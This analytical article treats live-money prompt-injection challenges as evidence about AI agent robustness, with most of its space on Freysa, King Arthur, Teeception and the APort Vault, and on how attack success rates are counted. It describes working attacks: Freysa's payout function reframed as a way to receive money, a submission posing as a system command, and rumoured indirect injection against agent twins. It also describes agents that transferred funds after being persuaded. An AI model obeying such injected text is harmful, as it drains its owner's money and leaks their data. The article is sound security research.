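# Live-money adversarial challenges as evidence about AI agent robustness

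## What a live-money challenge is and how its results are counted

A live-money challenge is a public invitation to defeat a running AI agent and win real money, either from the agent's own funds or from a posted prize. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a cryptocurrency wallet, that let it act as well as write. People have staged these challenges since late 2024, and the outcomes are evidence of how far an owner can trust an agent with money or private mail when strangers can write to it.

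The usual method of attack is prompt injection, meaning text written to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its owner or user. The attacker can put this text in a message to the agent (direct injection) or in material the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that the victim of an indirect attack is often the agent's own user. Both kinds work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text as a single stream, with no built-in boundary between them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) bases its advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* on this point.

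An agent with an inbox can leak what it has read, and an agent with a wallet can pay the attacker outright. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe off-the-shelf software that lets an agent manage its own wallet, and explain why a payment from one is so hard to undo. A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers hold copies, and once they accept a transfer no bank or administrator can call it back. (Issuers of some currency-pegged tokens can freeze funds, so there are exceptions.)

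The public blockchain records when funds moved and between which addresses, and anyone can check it without asking the organiser. Many laboratory tests instead rely on a judge, often another language model, to decide whether an attack worked, which leaves more room for error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's outputs. The judge reports failure rates of 46% and 60% because it misses more failures than it falsely reports for the first system and does the reverse for the second.

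The ledger does not identify the winner or show what caused the transfer. Addresses are pseudonymous, so a win by a stranger looks the same as a win by a friend of the organiser. A persuaded model, a stolen key and an ordinary software bug can all produce the same transfer, so an investigator needs the agent's logs to find the cause.

### Four sources of evidence

In some games, the agent holds the prize and players try to persuade it to pay out. Freysa, released in November 2024, is the first well-known example. Willison (2024) called it "a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive" in *0xfreysa/agent*.

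In other challenges, the agent guards something other than the prize money, such as a secret in its files, and the organiser pays whoever extracts it. The agent needs no wallet, but there is no on-chain record of its failure, so outsiders depend more on the organiser's account of who obtained what.

Thefts outside any game, such as the one in May 2026 that involved the chatbot Grok and the trading agent Bankr, are arguably the most realistic evidence, because nobody set rules or chose the attackers. A success rate is also hardest to calculate for these thefts, because the public seldom hears about the failed attempts that came before a successful one.

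In some prize competitions, attackers compete for real money but target simulated agents, and the inboxes, shops and code repositories are mock-ups. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with a $40,000 prize pool and 41 scenarios. These competitions are not strictly live-money challenges, because no deployed agent can lose anything, but they attract similar attackers and their records are far better.

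Tests in which an AI attacks wallets or smart contracts (programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain) measure a model's ability to steal rather than its robustness to attack.

### What a live test adds and what it gives up

For comparison, a typical laboratory benchmark is AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. An agent works on a legitimate task in a simulated office, banking, travel or messaging environment and encounters data that contains an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The tester controls the whole test and can run the same attack against several models or repeatedly against one.

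A fixed list of attacks goes out of date. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran AgentDojo on a Claude model from October 2024, and the strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The figures are dated, but the gap between them explains why evaluators want adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on the defence and the agent's earlier responses.

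Competitions draw attacks from motivated strangers, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives as the main reason to run them alongside benchmarks. A live challenge goes further because the strangers attack a real deployment, such as a wallet or mailbox, with whatever filters, permissions and configuration mistakes its owner has left in place, while a simulation contains only the mistakes its designers thought to include. The outcome is also a plain fact, namely whether the agent gave up the money or the secret.

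Organizers of a live-money challenge give up control over who attacks, how hard they try, and what they know. Cryptography contests had the same problem. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a prize provide 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all try the same things and know little about the subject. He imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his house. If the book stays on the shelf, the house may be secure, or no competent burglar heard of the offer, or one got in and decided to return when there was something better to take. Schneier made exceptions for a few contests, including the RSA factoring challenges, which worked because researchers already cared about the problem. Attacking AI agents may now attract similar interest, though this probably varies from one challenge to the next.

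The agents are not a random sample either, because owners choose which ones to expose. Repeating a challenge is even harder than sampling well, because the game ends once it pays out, and players in a second run may have read the winning message.

### Counting attacks

Most studies report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose 20 people send an agent 200 messages, aimed at 10 different goals such as leaking a password or paying a stranger. Four of the messages, written by two people, work and achieve three of the goals. The ASR is then 2% by message, 10% by person and 30% by goal.

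The success rate depends on whether it is calculated per chat or per submission. Dziemian and colleagues logged 271,588 chats, in which a participant tried an attack and saw the response, and 67,634 submissions, in which the participant then asked for a verdict. There were 8,648 successes. They divide by chats, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%, because participants tend to submit attacks that already look successful.

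Success within k attempts, by contrast, is the share of targets or scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k. For an agent that resists 98% of attempts (p = 2%), that chance is 18% within 10 tries, 64% within 50 and 87% within 100.

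Comparing a single-attempt success rate with a rate of success within k attempts is misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chat model comply with harmful requests. The study reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an established one. But the new method scored a success if the best of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the established method got only one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Similarly, a payout in a live game after several hundred messages means that one target was broken within several hundred attempts, which is not comparable to a benchmark's single-attempt rate.

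The formula also assumes the same p for every target, which is rarely realistic. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If each attack had worked 57% of the time, 25 independent tries would have raised the average to nearly 100%. Because it reached only 80%, success rates must have differed greatly between tasks, and repetition must have helped little on at least one.

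If nobody wins, the true success rate can still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication. For 300 failed attacks, the upper bound is about 1%.

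Treating each message as an independent trial is hard to justify here. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has carried out one trial. If 50 people each send 100 such messages and all fail, treating the 5,000 messages as independent gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.06% per message. Treating the 50 campaigns as the trials gives an upper bound of about 6% per campaign, which is more defensible provided the 50 people worked separately.

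Even without adaptation, messages from one person tend to resemble each other. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1+(m−1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per person and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For 1,000 messages from 40 people, 25 each, a modest correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 294 and raises the bound from 0.3% to 1%. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation, but there is no doubt that positive correlation raises the bound.

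A clean result also means little if the attackers would have failed against a weak agent too, or if they would normally have beaten a strong one. Suppose one kind of campaign breaks weak agents 90% of the time and strong agents 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the agent is weak by nine. If the rate for strong agents were 85% instead, one failure would lower those odds by only a third. Kaur recommends learning these rates from a control with a known weakness. For a live challenge, that would mean having the same crowd attack a deliberately weak agent.

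Games in which the agent holds the prize have the opposite problem, because they usually stop at the first success. If a game ends on the hundredth message, the estimated success rate per message is 1 in 100, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 27. Such estimates are also too high on average. When the true rate is 1%, a few games end almost immediately and give estimates such as 50% or 100%, which raise the mean estimate to about 4.7%.

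Statisticians have long had methods for estimating a success rate by sampling until a chosen number of successes, r, has occurred. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2010) gives the best unbiased estimate as (r−1)/(N−1), where N is the number of attempts. When r is 1, this estimate is zero, whether the game lasted ten messages or ten thousand. The paper also develops its own estimator, but the accuracy guarantees for it start at three successes. Real games fit the theory even less well, because it assumes a fixed success rate and players who can read earlier failures improve as they go. A single payout does show that a working attack exists, which no number of failed attempts could have ruled out.

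### The model and the system around it

In a live challenge, all of these rates describe the whole system under attack. Besides the model, that system may include a mail filter, a cap on message length and a policy layer, which is ordinary code outside the model that permits or refuses an action regardless of the model's output.

Suppose a model agrees to one fraudulent transfer in twenty, and a policy layer blocks every payment to an address that the owner has not approved. An attacker gets nothing without also finding a way onto the approved list. Without the policy layer, the attacker has a better than even chance of being paid within 14 independent tries. Conversely, a model that refuses every fraudulent request offers no protection if an intruder can read the file that holds the wallet's key. An unclaimed prize may therefore be due to the policy layer, and a theft may have more to do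 with careless permissions than with the model's errors. Separating the model's effect from that of the other parts requires a rerun with one part changed, which is routine in a laboratory but awkward with a live wallet.

Official advice focuses on the system around the model. NIST describes designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors can and will produce malicious output. The NCSC likens the model to a "confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An owner deciding whether to leave money in a particular agent's wallet therefore needs the failure rate of the complete system. Someone choosing a model to build into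 a different agent needs the model's own failure rate, which a live challenge seldom isolates.

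## Freysa: 482 paid messages against one agent

Freysa comes closer than most live-money challenges to testing the model alone, because its organisers put almost no other safeguards between a player's message and the money. The game opened on 22 November 2024 on Base, a low-fee network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message arguing that it should release a prize pool. If the model agreed, the sender received the whole pool and the game ended.

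The organisers put the agent's one rule, never to release the money, in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before any user's message. The Block's news report *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) quotes the closing line: "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." The agent could call two functions, approveTransfer and rejectTransfer, and an approval triggered the payout directly. According to Starlog's *Freysa*, a write-up of the game's code repository, no human, second signature or output filter stood in between. A policy layer that refused every payout would have protected the pool but made the game impossible to win.

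The prompt included an instruction to assume that a financial team would act on the model's decision, which suggested that someone would review an approval before any money moved. No such team existed. Nobody knows whether the instruction made the model more likely to approve, but players could see it and use it in their arguments.

Besides the prompt, players could read the source code and all other players' messages, along with the agent's replies. The agent also received at least part of this history. According to Starlog, each new message was sent to the model with ten or more earlier ones. The organisers advertised an agent that learned from every attempt, but it appears to have learned only in the sense that the text it read changed while the model stayed the same.

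### The fees and the pool

The pool started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent*, a summary of the repository's documentation. The first message cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a ceiling of $4,500. At that rate the fee doubled about every 89 messages. Players paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and 70% of each fee went into the pool.

The price of a message and the prize therefore rose together. Dividing the fee by the pool gives the break-even chance, which is the probability of success at which a message pays for itself on average. These figures follow from the published schedule:

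| Message | Fee | Pool before the message | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| 100 | $22 | $4,040 | 0.53% |
| 200 | $47 | $6,310 | 0.74% |
| 300 | $102 | $11,260 | 0.91% |
| 400 | $222 | $22,030 | 1.01% |
| 482 | $420 | $39,780 | 1.06% |

An early player could therefore break even with a much lower chance of winning than a late one. If the game had continued, the break-even chance would have levelled off at about 1.1% until the fee reached its ceiling near message 790. It would then have fallen, because the pool would have kept growing while the fee stayed fixed.

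It is less clear where the remaining 30% of each fee went. Bitcoinist reports that someone who examined the transactions found half of it going to the developers and the other half buying a token called FAI for the players. onchainlu's *Freysa* reports that FAI launched at about $0.000013, peaked at $0.075 and was at $0.027 in mid-February 2025. A player who kept the tokens may therefore have made money without beating the agent. But the rebate probably attracted few people at the time, since even Jarrod Watts, a developer whose account of the game Bitcoinist relied on, had not noticed it.

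The rules also covered what would happen if nobody won. After 1,500 messages a timer would start, and the game would end once an hour passed without a new message. The last sender would get 10% of the pool, and the other players would share the rest in proportion to how many messages each had sent. On the published schedule, the pool would have held about $2.7 million by then, so the last sender would have received about $265,000 for a $4,500 fee. People would then have had good reason to send a message whatever it said, and an observer could not have counted those messages as serious attacks. The game ended after 482 messages, so the timer never started.

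### The winning message

By 29 November, 195 people had taken part and 481 messages had failed. Some players had posed as security auditors, some had made philosophical or emotional appeals, and several had searched the prompt for loopholes. Message 482, from a player known as p0pular.eth, succeeded by persuading the model that the payout function was for accepting money and then offering a donation.

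The winner could leave the model's ban on sending money in place, because a model that treats an approval as an incoming payment can follow the ban and still empty the pool. Firmer wording of the ban would therefore probably not have helped. The weakness was that an attacker's message could change how the model interpreted its tool. A policy layer that checked which way the money was about to move would have worked regardless of how anyone described the tool.

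Accounts of the sums differ slightly. Bitcoinist puts the prize at 13.19 ether, which The Block valued at $47,316.05 and Willison at around $45,000. Willison gives the last fee as $444.36, while The Block's later article *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives $449.22. The published schedule yields a lower last fee, $420, and a smaller final pool, about $40,000. A rise in the price of ether during the week could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

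### What one success in 482 is worth

One success in 482 messages is a rate of 0.21%. If every message had the same independent chance of working, the 95% interval would run from about 0.005% (one in 19,000) to 0.8% (one in 130). Players would have had a 2.5% chance of winning within 482 messages at the lower rate, and a 2.5% chance of failing 481 times in a row at the upper rate. One of the 195 players succeeded, or 0.5%, and the average player sent only two or three messages.

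The last message cost about $444 and the prize was $47,000, so its sender needed about a 0.9% chance of winning to break even. That is slightly above the top of the interval, which suggests that the people who sent the last, most expensive messages were making a losing bet. If the FAI rebate was worth what it cost, the break-even chance drops to 0.8%, but the bet still looks poor.

But the chance of success probably wasn't constant, because players could read a public log of earlier failures. Suppose the first 400 messages had no chance of winning and only taught later players what to avoid. One win in the remaining 82 messages is a rate of 1.2%, which would make paying a late fee a reasonable bet after all. The record of 481 failures and one success fits this assumption as well as it fits a constant 0.21% chance, but the two imply very different risks for a second pool guarded by the same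 agent.

The rising fees also changed who played. A curious passer-by might spend $10 to send a joke, but someone paying more than $400 for the 482nd message probably had a plan. The growing pool also gave anyone with a strong attack a reason to hold it back, like the patient burglar in Schneier's example. The prize grew about fifteenfold between the first message and the last, though a player who waited risked somebody else winning first. If skilled players did wait, the early failures came disproportionately from people without a good idea and are weak evidence that the agent was robust.

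The agent was not quite constant either. The model received earlier messages along with each new one, so the same text could have drawn different responses at different times. A long run of refusals might have made another refusal more likely, or an earlier player's argument might have helped a later one succeed, but nobody tested which.

Dallas Card, who wrote about the game on a personal blog, points out that the model's temperature is also unknown. This setting controls how random the model's choice of words is. With randomness, any message has some chance of success, possibly a tiny one, and the winning message might have failed if its author had sent it a minute later. Without it, the same message with the same history always gets the same result, so the only uncertainty is whether anyone thinks of a message that works. The log doesn't show which was the case, because each message was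 tried only once.

Card compares the game to a slot machine because luck partly determined who first found a working prompt, and because the winnings came from other players who presumably knew many of the same tricks. The comparison slightly understates the winner's skill. Card also observes that the winning message combined techniques that had already worked on other models, and Bitcoinist describes p0pular.eth as having a record of solving blockchain puzzles. That player's chance of success may have been many times the average, while the chance for someone who simply asked nicely was perhaps close to zero. The 0.21% success rate combines these players and covers only the 482 messages people chose to pay for that week, so it is not a reliable guide to how the agent would fare against a competent attacker.

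### The open prompt and the model behind it

Willison is sceptical of challenges with hidden prompts but took this one more seriously because anyone could inspect the prompt and source code. When the prompt is hidden, outsiders cannot tell what the agent was asked to protect, whether it could pay out at all, or whether the organisers changed its instructions partway through. Attackers also spend much of their effort guessing at the set-up, so a long run of failures may reflect the secrecy more than the model's resistance. Freysa's players knew the set-up from the start, as a determined attacker on a real system might after some reconnaissance.

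The published program does not prove that the organisers' server was running it, and the public did not know who the organisers were. Sima (2024), in *Humans successfully persuaded AI to transfer a $47,000 bonus*, describes the founder as unknown when the game ended. onchainlu later named the creator as Srikar Varadaraj, founder of a company called Eternis, and described a newer design that runs the agent's sensitive operations inside secure hardware so that even its makers cannot tamper with them. Card mentions that at least one person online had called the game a scam because of problems on the blockchain side. However, the on-chain record shows that the prize left the pool, and Willison extracted a log of what was probably the winning conversation from the site's code, so outsiders have rather more evidence than in most of these games.

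The game's code is published, but the model behind the agent is not known for certain. Card says it was OpenAI's GPT-4. SourcePulse found that the repository's documentation did not specify the exact model or its configuration. Even if Card is right, by late 2024 "GPT-4" referred to a family of models that OpenAI had revised several times, so the name alone would not identify the version that paid out.

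Whichever version it was, it is old by now. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, cites the game as a sign of vulnerability "even in advanced AI systems", which was a fair description of the models of 2024. Since then, developers have trained their models specifically against injection. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) thinks this training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That would rule out most agents with a wallet like Freysa's.

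A small test of newer models with wallets points the same way. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model on ten wallet tasks each, six of which contained an indirect injection, such as a poisoned invoice or a fake service for moving funds between blockchains. In eight of the twelve runs with an injection, the model itself avoided the trap. In two more, one per model, the model proposed a deposit to the fake service, and a policy layer that allowed payments only to approved addresses refused it. In the other two, Haiku reported that it had tried to follow the injected instructions, but a safety filter in the agent software blocked the calls. The researchers told the agents they were working on a test blockchain, which may have made them more careful, and ran each injection only once per model. Freysa's attackers, by contrast, could write to the model directly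 and had hundreds of tries between them. The test therefore doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 would have kept Freysa's pool from being taken, though it probably would have lasted longer than the original model did.

OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classifies the payout as an incident that caused financial loss through an "unauthorized transfer". That is a strange description, because the game's rules promised the money to whoever could obtain it, and the players who lost their fees had paid them knowingly. The game is good evidence that a language model with sole control of a payment can misuse it, but it probably doesn't belong in a count of actual harms from AI agents.

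### The later Acts

The organisers called the first game Act I and later staged several more. The first five contests paid out over $103,000 in total, by onchainlu's count, but some are much more relevant to prompt injection than others.

Act II is the closest to a second trial. As in Act I, players tried to make the agent release its pool, and 70% of each fee went to the prize. The organisers lowered the maximum fee to $20 because the fees in Act I had put many people off. Someone won $12,920 with an approach The Block called "similar". Each message could add at most $14 to the pool, so if the pool again started at $3,000, it took at least about 700 messages to reach its final size. By the end, a player paying $20 needed only about a 0.15% chance of winning to break even, which made a speculative attempt much more attractive than in Act I.

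The second win makes it less likely that the first was a fluke of random sampling. The organisers had seen the message that beat Act I, and the same general kind of attack won the next game. Either they chose not to fix the weakness, perhaps because players soon leave a game that nobody can win, or their fix failed. Alea Research describes a second layer, called a "guardian angel", that screened messages for manipulation attempts. Starlog's account of the original code does not mention this filter, so the organisers may have added it after Act I. If it was in place for Act II, the winner got past both layers.

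In Act III, the goal was to get the agent to say "I love you" after a conversation of five messages. The organisers raised the pool's share of fees to 80% and capped the fee at $200, and the winner took $20,843. The organisers also hid the system prompt at first and revealed it over seven days, so for much of the game the contest lacked the feature that had impressed Willison. It also had less to do with injection, because saying the words was the outcome the rules described, and a player could reach it by holding the kind of conversation the organisers had asked for. According to Alea Research, the winner succeeded by patiently building a rapport. That may be evidence about how easily a chatbot falls into a role, but the winner does not seem to have replaced the organisers' instructions with new ones.

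Two side contests asked for contributions instead of attacks. In Encyclopedia Galactica, which paid $6,842, players submitted entries for a store of essential knowledge, and the organisers planned to disclose the scoring method later. In Meme Engine, the best guide to memes was supposed to win the pool. The $15,632 prize instead went to a submission that, Alea Research reports, triggered a test mode by posing as a system command. It is unclear whether the model or the code around it was at fault, but the episode is better evidence about the agent's security than Act III, even though the organisers had not asked for attacks. It also shows that people will look for exploits wherever an AI judge awards money, whatever the official task.

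Act IV dropped the single guardian. Each player created a "digital twin", an AI agent that represented its owner on a private social network, and the twins earned points mainly for their influence on one another. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV*, written in February 2025 while the contest was under way, reports more than 1,200 twins and a prize pool above $200,000. Owners could not post themselves, but some edited their twin's biography to change how it wrote. This does not count as injection because the game let owners steer their own agents this way.

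There were rumours of a real attack. Posts appeared on the network in the style of Pliny the Liberator, a well-known breaker of AI safeguards, and some observers speculated that the intruder had reached the twins through the live news they were reading. That would have been indirect injection against a large population of agents, which is much more interesting than another attack on a single wallet. The organisers had not confirmed a breach when Bankless wrote, and because the network was closed, outsiders could not tell an intruder from a player whose twin was imitating one.

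## King Arthur, Teeception and the APort Vault: later games with larger crowds

Freysa's first game drew 195 players. King Arthur, a similar game on the Solana blockchain, drew 14,959, according to a March announcement by its organiser, Stormrae (2026), a company that recruits members of the public to test AI systems. The game's agent held a prize pool in its own wallet, and players bought credits and tried to talk it into paying them. Stormrae put 70% of the credit sales into the pool. Players sent 64,526 prompts, and five people won a total of more than $28,000 in SOL, Solana's currency.

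### King Arthur's success rate

Five wins in 64,526 prompts is a rate of 0.008%, or one in 12,900. Freysa paid out once in 482 messages, a rate about 27 times as high. The gap is probably not due to luck. If each message to Freysa had a one in 12,900 chance of winning, the chance of a win within 482 messages would have been about 4%. Even so, the gap doesn't show that agents became 27 times more robust in a little over a year.

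Stormrae's announcement doesn't name the model or give its instructions, so the lower rate could come from a newer model, a better prompt or a filter in front of the model. The fees differed too. Players spent about $40,000, or 62 cents per prompt, if credit sales supplied all of the prize money and the winners took the whole pool. (Money left in the pool would raise that figure, and any contribution from Stormrae would lower it.) Freysa's published schedule implies an average of about $110 per message, which would have deterred far more of the casual attempts. King Arthur's prizes averaged about $5,600, compared with $47,000 for Freysa's single winner, so an expert had less reason to spend a week on King Arthur.

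A bigger crowd can by itself lower the win rate. Suppose King Arthur had attracted Freysa's 195 players plus 14,764 people with no chance of winning. The extra players would have added tens of thousands of prompts and no wins, making the same agent look far more robust.

Freysa's first game ended with its first payout, whereas King Arthur paid out five times, and Stormrae does not explain what happened after each win. If the organisers rewrote the prompt every time, the five winners beat five different defences, but if they changed nothing, later winners may have reused the first winner's idea. The estimated win rate also depends on how the game ended. The estimate of one in 12,900 holds if the game closed on a set date. If it closed on the fifth win, the unbiased formula for sampling until a fixed number of successes gives 4/64,525, or one in 16,100. The same formula puts Freysa's rate at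 zero, so the two rates could not be compared precisely even if both agents had used the same model.

The announcement omits the agent's wallet address. With it, anyone could confirm the five payments, their dates and their total, and trace the money that went into the pool. The numbers of participants and prompts would be much harder to check, because they presumably come from Stormrae's own database, and one person can open several accounts. The crypto news site The Defiant labelled the text as syndicated, and The Block ran it as a press release, so neither outlet independently confirms the claims.

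Stormrae calls King Arthur a record and compares it with the Generative Red Team Challenge, which drew roughly 2,500 people at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. King Arthur had more participants, but they averaged only about four messages each. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 164,208 messages from 2,244 users, or about 73 each. One attacker who revises an approach 70 times probably tests an agent harder than 17 people who try four times each.

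### Teeception's staked prompts

Freysa and King Arthur each set a crowd against one agent, so their results can't show how much of the agent's resistance came from the model and how much from the wording of its prompt. Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, created the code repository for *Teeception* (2024) six days after Freysa opened. In this game the wording varies too, because defenders write the agents' system prompts and stake cryptocurrency on them. Attackers pay for each attempt, and whoever breaks an agent takes the stake. The defender collects 20% of the attempt fees while the prompt holds, and gets the whole bounty if nobody breaks it before a deadline. The agents run in secure hardware, as in Freysa's later design.

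Defenders are therefore betting on their own prompts. Suppose the stake is $1,000 and the fee is $10 per attempt, ignoring any fees that go into the bounty. Each failed attempt earns the defender $2, so defending is profitable only if fewer than about one attempt in 500 succeeds, and attacking is profitable only if more than one in 100 does. At success rates in between, both sides lose money on average. If everyone is playing for profit, an attacker and a defender will both take part only when they disagree about how strong the prompt is.

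A game with many defenders could produce better evidence about prompts than a game with a single agent. If 50 defenders used the same model and attackers broke 40 of their prompts, the surviving ten might indicate which wording helps. But attackers choose their targets, and they may concentrate on prompts that are badly written or guard a large prize while leaving a mediocre one alone until its deadline. A prompt's survival is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many attempts it withstood. Nethermind's design helps somewhat by including a leaderboard that ranks unbroken prompts by time and number of attempts.

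Players had already written both attacks and defences in *Tensor Trust* (2023), a game set in a simulated bank. Each player protected an account with instructions and a secret access code. The game accepted a defence only if the correct code made the model grant access, so players couldn't win with an agent that refused everybody. Nethermind describes no equivalent check for Teeception, and an owner whose agent has to make some payments can learn little from a prompt that only refuses.

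Tensor Trust's players could also revise their defences after reading the full text and outcome of every attack on their account, or try those attacks on somebody else, according to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of the game's data. Top players reused attacks against lower-ranked accounts with weak defences.

Nethermind's description of Teeception includes no figures for attempts or broken prompts, and it lists the website and browser extension as unfinished. The design is interesting, but for now the game provides no evidence about any particular model.

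### The APort Vault's unclaimed $5,000

The APort Vault has produced far more data. Uchi Uchibeke, founder of APort Technologies, ran it in March 2026 to test the policy layer the company sells. It was a capture-the-flag contest, a computer security format in which players solve a series of set puzzles. At each of five levels a chatbot played a bank employee, and players tried to make it transfer money. The bank and its balances were simulated, but the contest offered real prizes of $500 for the first person to beat Level 3, $1,000 for Level 4 and $5,000 for Level 5.

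Uchibeke's *APort Vault CTF* reports 1,151 sessions and 4,526 attempts. There were probably fewer people than sessions. Uchibeke's post-mortem of the event, *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, reports 459 distinct internet addresses and 306 logged-in players.

Nobody won the $5,000 in 879 attempts at Level 5. Before any transfer went through, the policy layer checked it against a file of the agent's permissions, which APort calls a passport. Level 5's passport was empty, so the layer blocked all 1,911 transfers that the model requested and would have blocked any others. The layer never read the conversation, so a player who persuaded the model would still have received nothing.

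The post-mortem calls the level "unwinnable by design" and says that only a bug in the check could have produced a win. Players had some warning, because the event listing said that Level 5's agent had zero capabilities. But in *Can You Break an AI Guardrail?*, Uchibeke (2026) had asked players to find gaps in how the policy worked, "not code vulnerabilities", which seems to rule out the only way to win the money. During the contest, Uchibeke then advertised the level as a "full system bypass" in *We built a public CTF to stress-test AI agent guardrails ($6,500 prizes)* and claimed not to know whether anyone would crack it.

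Some players realized this. In the comments on CTFtime's *APort Vault CTF* (2026), one described trying different request formats and experimenting with the connection to the server, always getting the same refusal, and called the level "effectively unwinnable". Attempts like these tested the layer itself, but most of the others did not. If all 879 failures were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.34% on the success rate. But if hundreds of persuasive messages all lead to the same lookup in the same empty list, they are closer to a single trial than to hundreds of independent ones.

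The unclaimed prize is almost no evidence about the model. According to the post-mortem, attackers convinced the model 879 times. But *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a longer paper from September, discloses that the Level 5 prompt instructed the model to call the transfer tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. A model that requested a transfer was therefore following its owner's instructions, whether or not the player had been persuasive.

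### Where the model's decision mattered

At the lower levels the policy allowed some transfers, so the outcome depended partly on whether the model would request one. Uchibeke, in *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker*, gives these results, from a slightly earlier count:

| Level | Transfers the policy allowed | Attempts | Win rate | Transfer requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
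| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 788 | 74.6% | 586 | 1% |
| 2 | Three recipients, up to $2,500 | 916 | 15.4% | 416 | 66% |
| 3 | One recipient, up to $500 | 572 | 18.0% | 127 | 19% |
| 4 | One recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 1,371 | 87.2% | 1,397 | 15% |
| 5 | None | 877 | 0% | 1,909 | 100% |

Level 1 is the only level that tested the model more or less on its own, because the layer accepted nearly any payment. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that the model never requested a transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts, and players won almost all of the rest. But the event listing described the agent as "easily fooled", and the 74.6% failure rate comes from a tutorial with no prize, whose makers wanted most players to win.

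The model looks better at Level 3. At most 127 of the 572 attempts got it to request a transfer, since one attempt could contain several requests. At least 78% of attempts failed before the layer had anything to check, and the layer refused only about 24 requests. At Level 2, at least 55% of attempts failed in the same way. Some of those players may have given up early or not known an approved address, so these percentages are not refusal rates. Even so, the post-mortem's closing verdict, "The model is not trustworthy. The infrastructure is," fits poorly with these results.

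Level 4's 87.2% overstates the agent's failure, because the prompt told the agent to pay an approved recipient if the request carried a valid audit code. Players won by finding out the recipient and the code format, and the agent then made a payment that its instructions allowed. The more serious lapse came earlier, when the winner got the agent to reveal the format, which a layer that checks only transfers cannot prevent.

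The conditions also changed during the contest. One player complained on CTFtime that, several days in, the organisers had made Levels 2 to 4 solvable by adding a transaction history with the approved addresses. The player also said they had then used the players' attacks to tighten security. Uchibeke replied that the organisers had added only hints. In *1,149 Humans*, however, Uchibeke also says that they limited how often players could look up a recipient after someone won Level 4. The win rates therefore average over agents that were easier to beat on some days than on others.

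The post-mortem gives different figures, in which the refusal rate rises steadily from level to level. It seems to list attempts as transfer requests, because its total of 3,738 requests for Levels 2 to 5 is exactly the number of attempts at those levels. The table fits the published totals better. By those totals, 79% of all refusals came from Level 5, and the layer refused only one request in five at the other levels.

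*We Ran a $5,000 AI Agent Adversarial Testbed* (Uchibeke, 2026) emphasizes the comparison between the 74.6% at Level 1 and the zero at Level 5. The two levels had different policies, different prompts and different model temperatures (0.8 at Level 1 and 0.1 at Level 5), although the paper asserts that only the policy varied.

### The replay on fourteen models

The September paper makes a fairer comparison. Uchibeke ran 4,371 of the players' attacks against 14 models from eight companies, with and without the policy layer. Some runs used only an attacker's last message and others used the whole sequence. At Levels 2 to 4, the models alone paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. With the layer in place, this happened in none of 69,297 runs.

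That zero is useful confirmation that the code works, but any correct implementation would have produced it. The study counts a failure at these levels when money reaches a recipient who is not on the approved list, and the layer is designed to block those payments. Uchibeke describes the zero at Level 5 as "structural rather than empirical", and the description fits the lower levels nearly as well.

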